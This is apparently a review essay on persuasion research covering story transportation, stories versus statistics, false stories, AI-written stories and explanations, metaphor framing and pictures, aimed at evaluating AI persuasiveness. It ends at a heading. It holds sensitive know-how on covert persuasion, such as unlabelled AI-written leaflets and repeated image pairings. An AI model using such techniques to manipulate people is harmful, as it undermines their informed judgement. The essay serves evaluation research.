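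Green and Brock tested whether the link runs the other way, with people who already fear violence getting more absorbed in a story about it. They had recorded the beliefs of 50 people five to nine weeks before the experiment. Those earlier beliefs didn't predict absorption, but absorption did predict how far beliefs about psychiatric patients and injustice had changed. The paper's best evidence that absorption causes the change is its fourth experiment, in which reading instructions reduced absorption and story-consistent beliefs fell too. A smaller worry is that two of the scale's 15 statements are about whether the events are relevant to the reader's life and have changed it. Agreeing with these comes close to saying that the story had an effect, which would build part of the correlation into the scale.

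None of these comparisons measures a form effect, because nobody read a plain message that made the same claims as the story, including implied ones such as "Malls are less safe than people think".

### Absorbed in a story, attached to a character

Transportation is easy to confuse with identification, in which a reader temporarily takes on a character's perspective and goals. The two often occur together, but a reader can be gripped by "Murder at the Mall" without seeing it through any character's eyes. In the Weir Road story, a reader might identify with the narrator, who accepts a slower journey for the sake of neighbours like Ruth, or might follow the scene closely as a bystander.

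The difference between absorption and identification matters when a story contains a disagreement. Jonathan Cohen and colleagues (2015) had people read about two characters at an Israeli university who disagree over campus demonstrations about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Green and Appel report that people who were more absorbed ended up with more moderate views, as did people who identified with the character they had initially disagreed with. But people who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. An evaluation that recorded only absorption would miss this polarising effect, and one that recorded only the average change in opinion might find nothing, because the moderating and polarising effects could cancel out.

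Characters can also change people by example. Green and Appel describe a study on COVID-19 vaccination among African Americans in which a narrator who began as a sceptic and changed her mind was more effective than one who favoured the vaccine from the start. Readers felt more similar to the convert and had more empathy for her. Her story probably also conveys that a sensible person can have doubts and get over them.

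### Fewer objections, but not always more agreement

Green and Brock found it hard to observe counterarguing. They asked readers of the murder story to list their thoughts, planning to sort them into favourable and unfavourable, as researchers do with ordinary persuasive messages. But readers wrote things like "Horrifying" or worried about how the sister would cope. Such thoughts are neither for nor against restricting psychiatric patients. In the second experiment, readers who were more absorbed found fewer false notes in the story, which suggests they were less critical.

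A 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun supports the idea more directly. It pooled experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages conveying equivalent information, and it covered several kinds of resistance, including counterarguing, anger and the feeling that a message threatens one's freedom. Stories provoked less resistance overall, even when their persuasive purpose was obvious.

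People can resist a story in ways that don't look like objections. They may find it corny, as some readers might find Ruth's missing shoe. Green and Appel describe research in which people who thought story-based advertisements were cheesy or oversentimental became less absorbed in them, and a warning about persuasion made that reaction more common. Readers may also argue with a character, such as one who defends smoking, while accepting the story as a whole.

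Krause and Rucker (2020) found that stories tend to reduce the attention people give to arguments. A story can therefore help when the arguments are weak, but it can make strong arguments less persuasive. If residents would find a fall from 12 collisions to 7 convincing on its own, the campaigner might do better to leave out the story about Ruth. A vague claim that the closure "should improve safety" might be more persuasive after the story, since fewer readers would stop to ask by how much.

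Transportation also seems to affect belief in what a story's events imply more than belief in facts that someone states in it. Fazio and colleagues (2015) planted false facts in stories and in plain lists. Transportation made no difference to how many of the false facts readers later repeated, and readers picked up more of them from the lists. So having a character state a false statistic may do little to help a model spread it, whereas telling Katie's story may do quite a lot to make people feel unsafe at the mall.

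### The size of the effect

The measured size of the effect depends on what researchers compare the story with. Many have compared more absorbed people with less absorbed ones, as Green and Brock did. Van Laer and colleagues (2014) found in a meta-analysis of 76 articles that the more absorbed people are, the more their feelings, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour agree with the story. This supports the theory of transportation, but it doesn't show whether adding a story to a message makes it more persuasive.

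Other experiments compare a story with no message or an unrelated one, which gives a total effect. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 such comparisons of films, television and radio dramas. The effects were 0.28 standard deviations for attitudes, 0.32 for beliefs, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. If residents' support for the Weir Road closure had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.28 would be 7 points. An earlier meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) found correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, which convert to slightly larger effects of about 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations. Laboratory and online experiments tended to produce larger effects than those in natural settings, so the online experiments common in AI research may overstate the effects elsewhere.

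The closest test of a form effect compares a story with a non-narrative message that has equivalent content. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any type of outcome. With so few comparisons, the analysis could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, reached a more favourable result from 14 studies. Stories changed attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did, though not beliefs. The results may differ because Oschatz and Marker accepted any non-narrative message as the comparison, whereas Rahmani and colleagues required equivalent information. If so, part of the advantage in the earlier analysis came from the stories' content rather than their narrative form.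 However, the two analyses also differ in other ways, such as Oschatz and Marker's inclusion of printed stories.

Whether stories persuade better than statistics depends on the outcome measured. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, likewise found that stories raised intentions and the sense of risk, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on other features of the message. This may help explain the chatbot results, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political positions, where statistics seem to do comparatively well. Stories might have done better if the study had measured whether people signed a petition or donated.

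Some results go against the theory. *Narratives or not?* reports an online experiment with 593 parents about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Among parents who weren't ready to consider it, plain messages raised intentions more than stories did. If stories work by lowering resistance, they should have helped these parents most. Parents who were already considering vaccination responded to both formats.

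The medium may matter too. *Vaccine communication*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of health messages in which audio and video stories had significant effects but printed ones did not. This would suggest that stories a chatbot tells in text are less likely to persuade. But Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media, and "Murder at the Mall" was a printed story.

Research on correcting false beliefs has a similar problem with comparisons. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* notes that studies favouring corrections in story form often compared them with no correction at all. Studies that found no benefit tended to use short texts like those on social media, which may not have absorbed readers. Ecker and colleagues (2020), for example, found no difference between story and non-story corrections, but their corrections were under 150 words, and the Weir Road message is half that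 length.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. An experiment in which everyone has to read the message can't detect this. A chatbot that tells good stories might persuade more people because they keep talking to it, even if each minute of conversation is no more persuasive.

### What people remember the next day

The comparisons so far have mostly measured effects soon after people read or watched something, which may overstate the effect of statistics. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a story as a qualitative account of a single case and a statistic as a numerical summary of many cases. Participants received a story about the reviews of one imaginary product, a statistic about the reviews of another, and no information about a third. They then estimated what share of each product's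 reviews were positive, both immediately and a day later.

Statistics changed the estimates more at first, but after a day they had lost about 73% of their effect, while stories had lost only 32%. Suppose a statistic moves people's estimates by 10 points and a story moves them by 6. The next day, the statistic's effect is 2.7 points and the story's is 4.1. At these rates, any story that starts with more than about 40% of the statistic's effect has the larger effect after one day.

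Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to recall. People who think about a product the next day recall the story more easily than the number. Writing for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they argue that this can make misconceptions persist when memorable stories are unrepresentative. Their comparison varies the evidence as well as its form, because one review carries different information from a summary of many. Participants also had no reason to care about the products. Residents who had argued about Weir Road for months might well remember the 12 collisions.

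Oschatz and Marker found that stories still had a larger effect than non-narrative messages on attitudes and intentions at follow-up, and a larger effect on behaviour too. They had considered that the advantage of stories might vanish with time, stay the same or grow. Their results count against the prediction that the effects of stories fade faster, which draws on the elaboration likelihood model. In that model, lasting attitudes come from careful thought, and absorbed readers supposedly do less of it. Rahmani and colleagues also found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, although many of the immediate and delayed figures came from different studies.

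In Appel and Richter (2007), participants read a fictional story containing true or false assertions about the real world. The story influenced their beliefs more after two weeks than right after reading, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget a reason for doubt, such as "I read that in a novel", sooner than they forget the information itself. Another possibility is that deeply absorbed readers keep thinking about the story. In either case, an evaluation that measures opinions only at the end of a conversation could underestimate how persuasive stories are relative to facts.

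### When people know that a story is irrelevant

A correction may not remove a story's influence. In an experiment by Green and Donahue (2011), readers learned after finishing a story that it was false, either because of an error or because the author had deceived them. They disliked the deceptive author, but their attitudes had still shifted toward the story.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured this kind of leftover influence more precisely in *Learning From False Stories*. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts rated an imaginary company positively, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Without any evidence, the best estimate was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, alone or with about 100 words of explanation, and afterwards learned whether it was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, they should have returned to 50%.

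After an irrelevant verdict alone, participants' estimates stayed 1.3 percentage points from 50%, in the direction of the verdict. When the verdict came with an explanation, they stayed 4.2 points away. The gap was still about 3 points in a follow-up experiment where participants knew before reading that the material was irrelevant. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after the explanations, although those estimates were less accurate. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the explanation hadn't influenced them, so asking people what persuaded them would miss that third.

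In a way, this design avoids the problem of matching claims. Nothing an analyst says about another company is evidence about this one, so the correct effect is zero whatever the message contains. But it isn't clear that the story form caused the extra 3 points. The "stories" have no plot. The one that Musolff and colleagues reproduce praises a company's executives for vision, discipline and composure, without describing anything they did. When the researchers used more neutral text, the extra effect shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. People may have found it harder to discard several favourable claims than one. Musolff and colleagues prefer the explanation that vivid, one-sided text makes people imagine a good or bad company, and that this image remains after the correction. Their recordings of people describing the companies aloud fit this account, because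 tone of voice followed the discarded explanation more closely than the discarded verdict alone.

### Stories written by AI

Early experiments on AI-written stories are now mostly of historical interest because they used models far weaker than today's. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) reports three experiments comparing stories by GPT-4 with human-written ones from earlier research and public campaigns. The AI stories were often just as absorbing and persuasive, and readers generally counterargued less.

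That combination fits the theory poorly. If absorption lowers counterarguing, and lower counterarguing increases persuasion, then stories that provoke fewer objections should be more absorbing, more persuasive, or both. Perhaps GPT-4's prose was smooth enough to give readers nothing to object to, but not vivid enough to persuade them more. Chu and Liu describe it as fluent and coherent but lacking creativity and lived experience.

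Telling readers that an AI had written a story consistently made it less absorbing and increased counterarguing. Labelling "Murder at the Mall" as fiction had no such effect, so readers seem not to mind invented events as long as a person invented them. Messingschlager and Appel (2024) also found that an AI label reduced absorption, by nearly half a standard deviation for stories set in the present day but by less for science fiction.

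These label effects may help explain why the storytelling prompt added so little to chatbots' persuasiveness, since people usually know or suspect that they are talking to an AI. But the same model could write a leaflet that a campaigner signs with her own name, and readers would see no AI label. Chatbot studies may therefore understate how persuasive AI-written stories can be in other settings.

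In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's stories with those of students rather than professional writers. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on an assigned subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 tasks to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 readers got one of the 200 stories without knowing who had written it. Readers found the AI stories about as novel and entertaining as the students' but less absorbing.

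Word counts showed that ChatGPT used fewer personal pronouns, fewer words for time, space and motion, and more words for positive emotions. The shortage of pronouns statistically accounted for the difference in absorption. This makes some sense, because "she" and "I" keep the reader close to a character. But Appel and colleagues didn't add pronouns to any story to see whether it became more absorbing. A writer who uses many pronouns probably also stays closer to the characters in other ways, which could make the story more absorbing too. The stories were meant to entertain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the less absorbing ones would have persuaded less.

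In a conversation, the user can tell stories too. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people consider controversial topics by either reading a statement or debating a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Shifts on either side were most common in exchanges where the person had told a personal story. People who are already reconsidering may be more willing to talk about themselves, so the stories may not be the cause. Even so, the finding is a reason to examine what a model prompts its users to say as well as its own output.

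### Explanations in prose

Some AI researchers use "narrative" for any explanation in connected prose, with or without characters and events. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, so its experiment provides little evidence about transportation, but it does show how a change in presentation can affect the trust people place in an AI.

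In the study, 320 people judged 20 cases each. Depending on their group, they decided whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing more. The others also read an explanation of the prediction that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

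People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. An analysis that wasn't planned in advance suggested this was because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

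The claims varied less here than in most experiments on stories, because the explanations drew on facts already in the table. But the explanations also added claims about how those facts related to the outcome. A sentence such as "Few absences suggest that this student will pass" is a small argument, and some people may have followed the prediction because they accepted the argument.

The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, didn't clearly increase reliance, and people took longer to decide after reading them. Readers may have noticed the attempt to persuade them and become suspicious, as Aristotle warned that audiences do.

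## How metaphors steer reasoning

Readers who recognize an exaggerated explanation may still miss a metaphor, which can be a single word. Metaphorical framing describes one subject in terms of another so that some features and remedies stand out. In the best-known experiments, people who read that crime was a beast were 17 or 18 percentage points more likely to propose tougher law enforcement than people who read that it was a virus. Later experiments found a smaller difference or none, and in the research as a whole, metaphors are only slightly more persuasive than plain wording.

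### From source to target

The usual account comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a paper on vaccine metaphors, explains that people understand one subject (the target) by borrowing what they know about another (the source). Someone who says "she shot down all my arguments" is treating argument (the target) as war (the source). The goal of a war is to win, so this person will probably try to win the argument too.

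In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) applied this account to crime. Readers first need some idea of how a metaphor's source works, so they asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find out where it came from and stop it spreading, for instance with a vaccine or hygiene lessons, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it, then kill or cage it.

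Readers match the parts of a metaphor's source to the parts of its target. If crime is a virus, residents are people who might catch it. Readers then apply the source's remedy to the target, so better schools and less poverty correspond to vaccines and hygiene. If crime is a wild animal, prison corresponds to the cage.

The same matching leads readers to overlook parts of a problem. Few people ask what made a beast hungry, so calling crime a beast gives them little reason to think about unemployment. A virus has no intentions, so calling crime a virus draws attention away from the offender's choice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, cite the economist Paul Krugman, who objected to the claim that a stimulus deal would "jump-start" the US economy because he thought the economy needed sustained support rather than the single jolt that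 starts a stalled car.

*The Double Framing Effect of Emotive Metaphors in Argumentation* describes the view that a metaphor can also work like an argument with a missing premise. "Weir Road is an artery" supplies one premise. Readers may add another, that nobody should block an artery, and conclude that the road must stay open. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about blood vessels. Ervas, Ledda and colleagues (2018), in *Creative Argumentation*, tested people on such fallacies. When the conclusion was plausible, people found the fallacy harder to detect if the metaphor was conventional than if it was new. "Artery" is a stock word for a busy road, so this fallacy may be one of the harder ones to spot.

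### A beast or a virus in Addison

In their main experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about crime in an invented city. For half of them, the report began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison", and for the other half, it began by calling crime a virus infecting the city. Later in the report, crime was "lurking in" every neighborhood in the beast version and "plaguing" every neighborhood in the virus version. Both versions gave the same statistics, with reported crimes rising over three years from 46,177 to more than 55,000 and murders from 330 to more than 500.

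The students wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police or longer sentences) and reform (such as tackling poverty or improving schools). In later experiments, the two versions differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". The table shows how many people favoured enforcement.

| Experiment | Task | People | Beast | Virus | Difference (pp) |
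|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | Propose a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% | +18 |
| 2011, one word | Propose a solution | 253 | 71% | 54% | +17 |
| 2011, one word in the first sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | +18 |
| 2011, one word in the last sentence | Choose an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| 2013, one word (three experiments) | Choose the best policy from a list | 939 | 42% | 31% | +11 |

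In the fourth row, the metaphor came right before the question, when it should have been freshest in people's minds, yet it had no significant effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by organising what people read after it. For example, in the one-word report the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could bring to mind an immune system after "virus" and a broken fence after "beast". In another experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word. The two groups' proposals didn't differ, so thinking of the animal or the disease wasn't enough to change what people proposed.

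The 2011 paper emphasises that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did. In its experiments, Republicans were only 8 or 9 points more likely than other people to favour enforcement. But in the 2013 experiments the gap was about 22 points, twice the difference the metaphors made, so the comparison with party politics is a poor guide to how powerful metaphors are.

Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, 3% of the students picked it out as the most influential part of the report, and no more than 15% did in any of the others. Most people pointed to the statistics. They may have wanted to look rational, so in 2013 Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half could remember the metaphor or something close to it. Of these, 54% had chosen a policy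 that fitted their metaphor, compared with 56% of those who couldn't remember it. This is decent evidence that people don't need to remember a metaphor for it to affect them, though they may have noticed the word and then forgotten it.

### Four experiments without an effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, criticized these experiments for comparing readers of one metaphor only with readers of another. Calling crime a beast might have increased support for enforcement, calling it a virus might have reduced it, or both. Without a plain message as a baseline, the experiments couldn't measure the effect of using a metaphor instead of plain language.

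The other problem was that the one-word version contained more than one metaphor. Addison had been "in good shape" and now had to "regain its strength". These phrases could have kept readers thinking of the beast or the virus.

Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also rewrote the rest of the report without the supporting metaphors, so that Addison had been "secure" instead of "in good shape". In two of their four experiments, they asked people to rank five crime policies both before and after reading.

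None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so they are weak evidence against one. The fourth had 1,026 people, which gave it about an 80% chance. Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two policies involved enforcement, and the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference either.

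Reading the report changed people's minds, whichever version they saw. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment, in Dutch, and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second. The report's content seems to have caused the change, with no detectable effect from its form, though people who are asked the same question twice may also assume that the researchers expect a change and answer accordingly.

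### One policy changes sides

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), that the effect had existed from the start. Their argument depended on whether one of the five policies, developing neighborhood watch programs and doing more community outreach, counted as enforcement or reform. In 2011, 35 people had rated the policies from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement) and given this one an average of 59, so both teams had counted it as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the survey in 2014 with 242 people, the average was 37, which made it a reform.

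About a quarter of people chose this policy, so recoding it changed the results a lot. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the relevant part of the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own, for a total of 876 people. Under the old coding, virus readers favoured enforcement more than beast readers did, the opposite of the expected effect, but under the new coding, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. In their reply, they present this as a successful replication.

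The evidence is weaker than that, because a difference of 4.4 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.16). The significant result in the reply comes from a statistical model that also accounts for age, sex and politics, and lets the metaphor's effect differ between men and women. In the usual reading of such a model, the significant figure is the effect on women, and the estimated effect on men is almost exactly zero. The 2011 paper had found that metaphors influenced men and women equally.

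The shift in support for neighborhood watches is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how anyone codes the policy. Of the people who read about a virus, 31.6% chose neighborhood watches, compared with 20.3% of those who read about a beast. A separate matching task suggests that this is the effect the theory predicts, since people linked neighborhood watches with the virus more than with the beast. However, Thibodeau and Boroditsky first noticed the pattern in the other team's public data and then followed it up, so for that experiment at least, the new coding explains a result they already knew.

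They also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols won the support of 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The reply gives a p-value of 0.039, from a test of whether more than half of all choices fitted the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

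*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) was inconclusive. Its 115 participants proposed their own solutions, as in the first Addison experiment. Describing crime as a beast led to more enforcement proposals than describing it as a virus, but the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. It was no longer significant when the researchers included people who had proposed both kinds of measure equally, as the original researchers had done. Whether the text said crime was a virus or was like one made no overall difference.

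The difference between two opposed metaphors is probably real but modest, perhaps 5 to 8 points when people choose from a list. The original 18 points may be a fair estimate for people who have to think of a solution themselves, but only the small German study has tested that since.

The Addison experiments still provide no good evidence that either metaphor is more effective than plain wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that "Crime is a problem" isn't a neutral baseline. When people rated how severe each phrase made crime seem, from 0 to 100, it scored 58, compared with 80 for the beast and 78 for the virus. "Crime is a horrific problem" scored 81, but people found it much more conventional than either metaphor. They are right that no wording is neutral in every respect, but measuring what a metaphor adds requires a comparison, and a plain phrase of equal severity seems a reasonable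 choice.

The metaphors may also have conveyed different claims. Someone who reads crime described as a beast may infer that a few dangerous offenders commit most of Addison's crimes, a factual claim that local police could check. None of these experiments asked readers what they thought the report claimed, so part of any difference could be a content effect.

### When the remedy continues the metaphor

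A writer can use a metaphor in a single word or extend it through the whole message. In *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare tested the effect of extending a metaphor to the proposed remedies. They gave 988 people short texts on ten issues, including crime, housing and a mistake at a medical clinic. Each text used one of two metaphors or none, and ended with a choice between two answers.

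Sometimes the answer choices continued the metaphors with fitting verbs. After reading about crime, for example, people could choose to "treat" the problem by reforming education or "attack" it with more street patrols. In other cases, the researchers swapped these verbs or left them out.

If the metaphors had no influence, about 50% of choices would fit them. With plain answers the figure was 51.3%, or a difference of about 3 points between the two metaphors. With fitting verbs it was 54.9%, or about 10 points. The effect was largest, at about 18 points, for the five issues where the verbs clearly suited one metaphor better than the other. Crime wasn't one of them, since people also talk about attacking a virus.

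Both the matching words and the underlying comparison seem to matter, as Thibodeau and colleagues suggest. If people who had read "beast" were only picking the answer with "attack" in it, swapping the verbs should have led them towards the answer that didn't fit the metaphor's logic. The share choosing the answer that did fit should then have fallen well below 50%, but it was 50.1%.

Putting the metaphor in the answers makes this an odd test of persuasion by the text, but it resembles how a chatbot could use metaphor in a conversation. A chatbot can call crime a virus in its first reply and describe its preferred policy as a treatment ten minutes later, when the user is deciding what to support. On this evidence, an evaluation that counted metaphors only in the description of the problem would miss an important part of how they persuade.

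### The average effect of a metaphor

The Addison experiments are famous, but many other studies have compared metaphors with literal wording. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined the early ones and found a correlation of r = 0.07 between using a metaphor and attitude change. A standard formula converts this into standard deviations, the unit used above for stories:

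d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.14 / √(1 − 0.0049) ≈ 0.14

On the Weir Road scale, again with a standard deviation of 25 points, a metaphor with this effect would add 3.5 points. A randomly chosen reader of the metaphor would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 800 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

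A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found r = 0.09 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.12). *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) examined only political messages, in 91 studies with 34,783 participants. The table converts all the estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | d | Points on the Weir Road scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard, overall | 0.14 | 3.5 |
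| Studies from 2001 to 2015 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Brugman and colleagues, overall | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Brugman and colleagues, metaphorical words | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Brugman and colleagues, metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| Sopory and Dillard, best conditions | 0.93 | 23 |

The first Addison experiments are not in the political average, because they had no version without a metaphor.

A metaphorical "concept", as Brugman and colleagues use the term, doesn't need any metaphorical words. In the "game frame", for example, news about an election concentrates on who is winning. An article about the polls treats the election as a race even if it never uses the word. But it also makes different claims from an article about the candidates' policies, so a content effect could account for much of the larger estimate for concepts, 0.22. The estimate for words, 0.04, is closer to a form effect.

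That estimate also combines outcomes with different effects. Metaphorical words changed beliefs by 0.27 standard deviations but attitudes by only 0.03. Beliefs here include judgements about who is to blame and how serious a threat is, which a metaphor might imply without stating. The change in beliefs may therefore come largely from implied claims. Only 16 studies measured the effect on beliefs, and its interval runs from 0.06 to 0.48.

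Publication bias may have inflated the averages. If journals prefer positive results, they will tend to publish small studies only when those studies happen to find large effects. Brugman and colleagues found larger effects in smaller studies. The average effect was 0.13 in journals and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference could be due to chance. Another test estimated that only one study was missing and left the average unchanged. The researchers conclude that the true effect could be smaller than their estimate.

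Sopory and Dillard found that the correlation rose to 0.42 (the last row of the table) when a message used a single new metaphor, didn't extend it, introduced it early and applied it to a familiar subject. This is weak evidence that a well-chosen metaphor can add 23 points. The meta-analysis tested seven factors that might change the effect, and each extra condition leaves fewer studies to average. Picking the best combination afterwards also favours studies whose results were high by chance.

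The fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues is a rough test of the recipe. Its rewritten report had one metaphor, in the first sentence, on a familiar subject, and people in the 2015 survey rated "beast" and "virus" as fairly unconventional ways to describe crime. The report therefore came close to following the recipe, but the beast, virus and problem versions produced almost the same results. An effect near 0.93 would have been obvious with that many readers. The advice not to extend a metaphor also fits poorly with the results of Thibodeau and colleagues.

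Sopory and Dillard compared six explanations of why metaphors persuade when they do, including that they please readers or reduce counterarguing. The evidence best supported the explanation that a metaphor helps readers organise the message, which fits the finding that the beast and virus metaphors had no effect when they appeared in the last sentence. Metaphors made almost no difference to how competent or trustworthy the speaker seemed. Stories and metaphors may therefore need different tests, since a measure of counterarguing could detect the effect of a story but not that of a metaphor.

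Researchers wrote the metaphors in all these experiments, and participants usually read them once, in a short text. Chatbots may already be using metaphor in persuasion studies that weren't designed to test it. For example, the information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 asked for analogies. If those analogies had an effect of just 1 point, the estimate for metaphorical words, that would equal nearly half of the prompt's 2.3-point advantage over a basic prompt, though the models probably used some analogies with the basic prompt too.

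## How pictures and vivid language persuade

A picture can work as a metaphor, make a product more likeable by association, or make the claim beside it feel true. The measured effects on belief are mostly small. In recent experiments, for example, photographs that gave no evidence for a claim raised the share of people who accepted it by about 3 or 4 percentage points. It is harder to say how much AI-generated pictures change attitudes, because most studies of them have recorded feelings, ratings or likes instead.

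### Claims that viewers supply themselves

One advertisement for Charmin toilet paper shows a fluffy bear using the product, and viewers infer that the paper is soft without being told. McQuarrie and Phillips (2005), in *Indirect Persuasion in Advertising*, found that metaphors like this one, whether in pictures or in words, make consumers receptive to several favourable conclusions about a brand. Consumers drew these conclusions more spontaneously from pictures than from words. Someone who sees the bear might also conclude that making the paper does little harm to forests, a claim Charmin would need evidence to make in writing.

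Paul Messaris, a communication scholar, explained in *Visual Persuasion* (1997) why pictures are suited to hinting at claims. Pictures have no equivalent of words such as "because" and "unlike", which specify how one claim relates to another. Two photographs side by side could show a cause and its effect, a likeness or a contrast, and viewers have to decide which. An advertiser can therefore suggest a claim and later deny having made it.

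A cigarette advertisement with a photograph of a healthy-looking couple riding through the mountains may leave some people with the idea that smoking the brand keeps you fit. That idea is false, and a regulator could act against a company that printed it in words. If the company printed only the photograph, it can answer that it just showed some scenery.

A picture lets an advertiser deny having made a claim, but it also leaves the advertiser unable to control what viewers conclude. Some residents who see the photograph of children cycling down an empty Weir Road may conclude that closing the road would make it safe for families. Others may notice that the street has no customers and worry about the bakery. Only the viewers can say which claims the picture conveyed, since the person who chose it may not know.

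If a picture persuades better than a plain message stating the same claims, people may have accepted the conclusion more readily because they reached it on their own.

### Liking by association

A pleasant picture can also persuade without suggesting anything specific about a product. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like a thing more or less because it has repeatedly appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. De Houwer, Thomas and Baeyens (2001), in *Associative Learning of Likes and Dislikes*, reviewed 25 years of research and found that experimenters had produced the effect with many kinds of materials and procedures, though it depended on certain conditions.

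In a typical experiment, the researcher picks two unfamiliar logos that people neither like nor dislike. One logo appears several times with pleasant photographs and the other with unpleasant ones. People then rate each logo, and the difference between the ratings is the conditioning effect. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) point out that the logos have to appear alone in this last step, because otherwise people might be rating the photographs.

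*The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (Gorn, 1982) reports the best-known experiment in advertising. Gorn showed students a slide of a pen while playing either music from the film *Grease*, which they liked, or classical Indian music, which they didn't. When the students chose a free pen afterwards, 79% of the *Grease* group took the colour they had seen on the slide, compared with 30% of the other group. Kellaris and Cox (1989) tried three times to get a similar result and failed. They suspected that Gorn's students had guessed what he was looking for.

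A difference of 49 points after a minute of music was probably an overestimate. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies in *Evaluative conditioning in humans* and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. That would be 13 points on the Weir Road scale, more than most estimates for stories or metaphors. But experimenters usually condition people to like or dislike things they have no opinion about, such as a made-up brand. Residents who have argued about the road for months would probably be much harder to persuade.

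The effect also seems to depend on people noticing the pairings. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects among people who were aware of them. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,478 participants by repeating an experiment famous for conditioning people without their awareness. They found a small effect when they used the original rule for excluding people who had noticed the pairings, but no effect when they used any of three other rules. Conditioning is therefore less secret than its reputation suggests, though people who notice that a candidate always appears in sunshine may still not realise that this makes them like her more.

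Walther and colleagues describe research in which the effect grew with each repetition of the pairing and levelled off after about 20. A chatbot that illustrates a single answer gives its user one pairing, but a campaign that uses an image generator for all its posts could show the same candidate in warm evening light 20 times in a week. An evaluation that shows each person one picture once would miss most of this effect.

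### Photographs that make claims feel true

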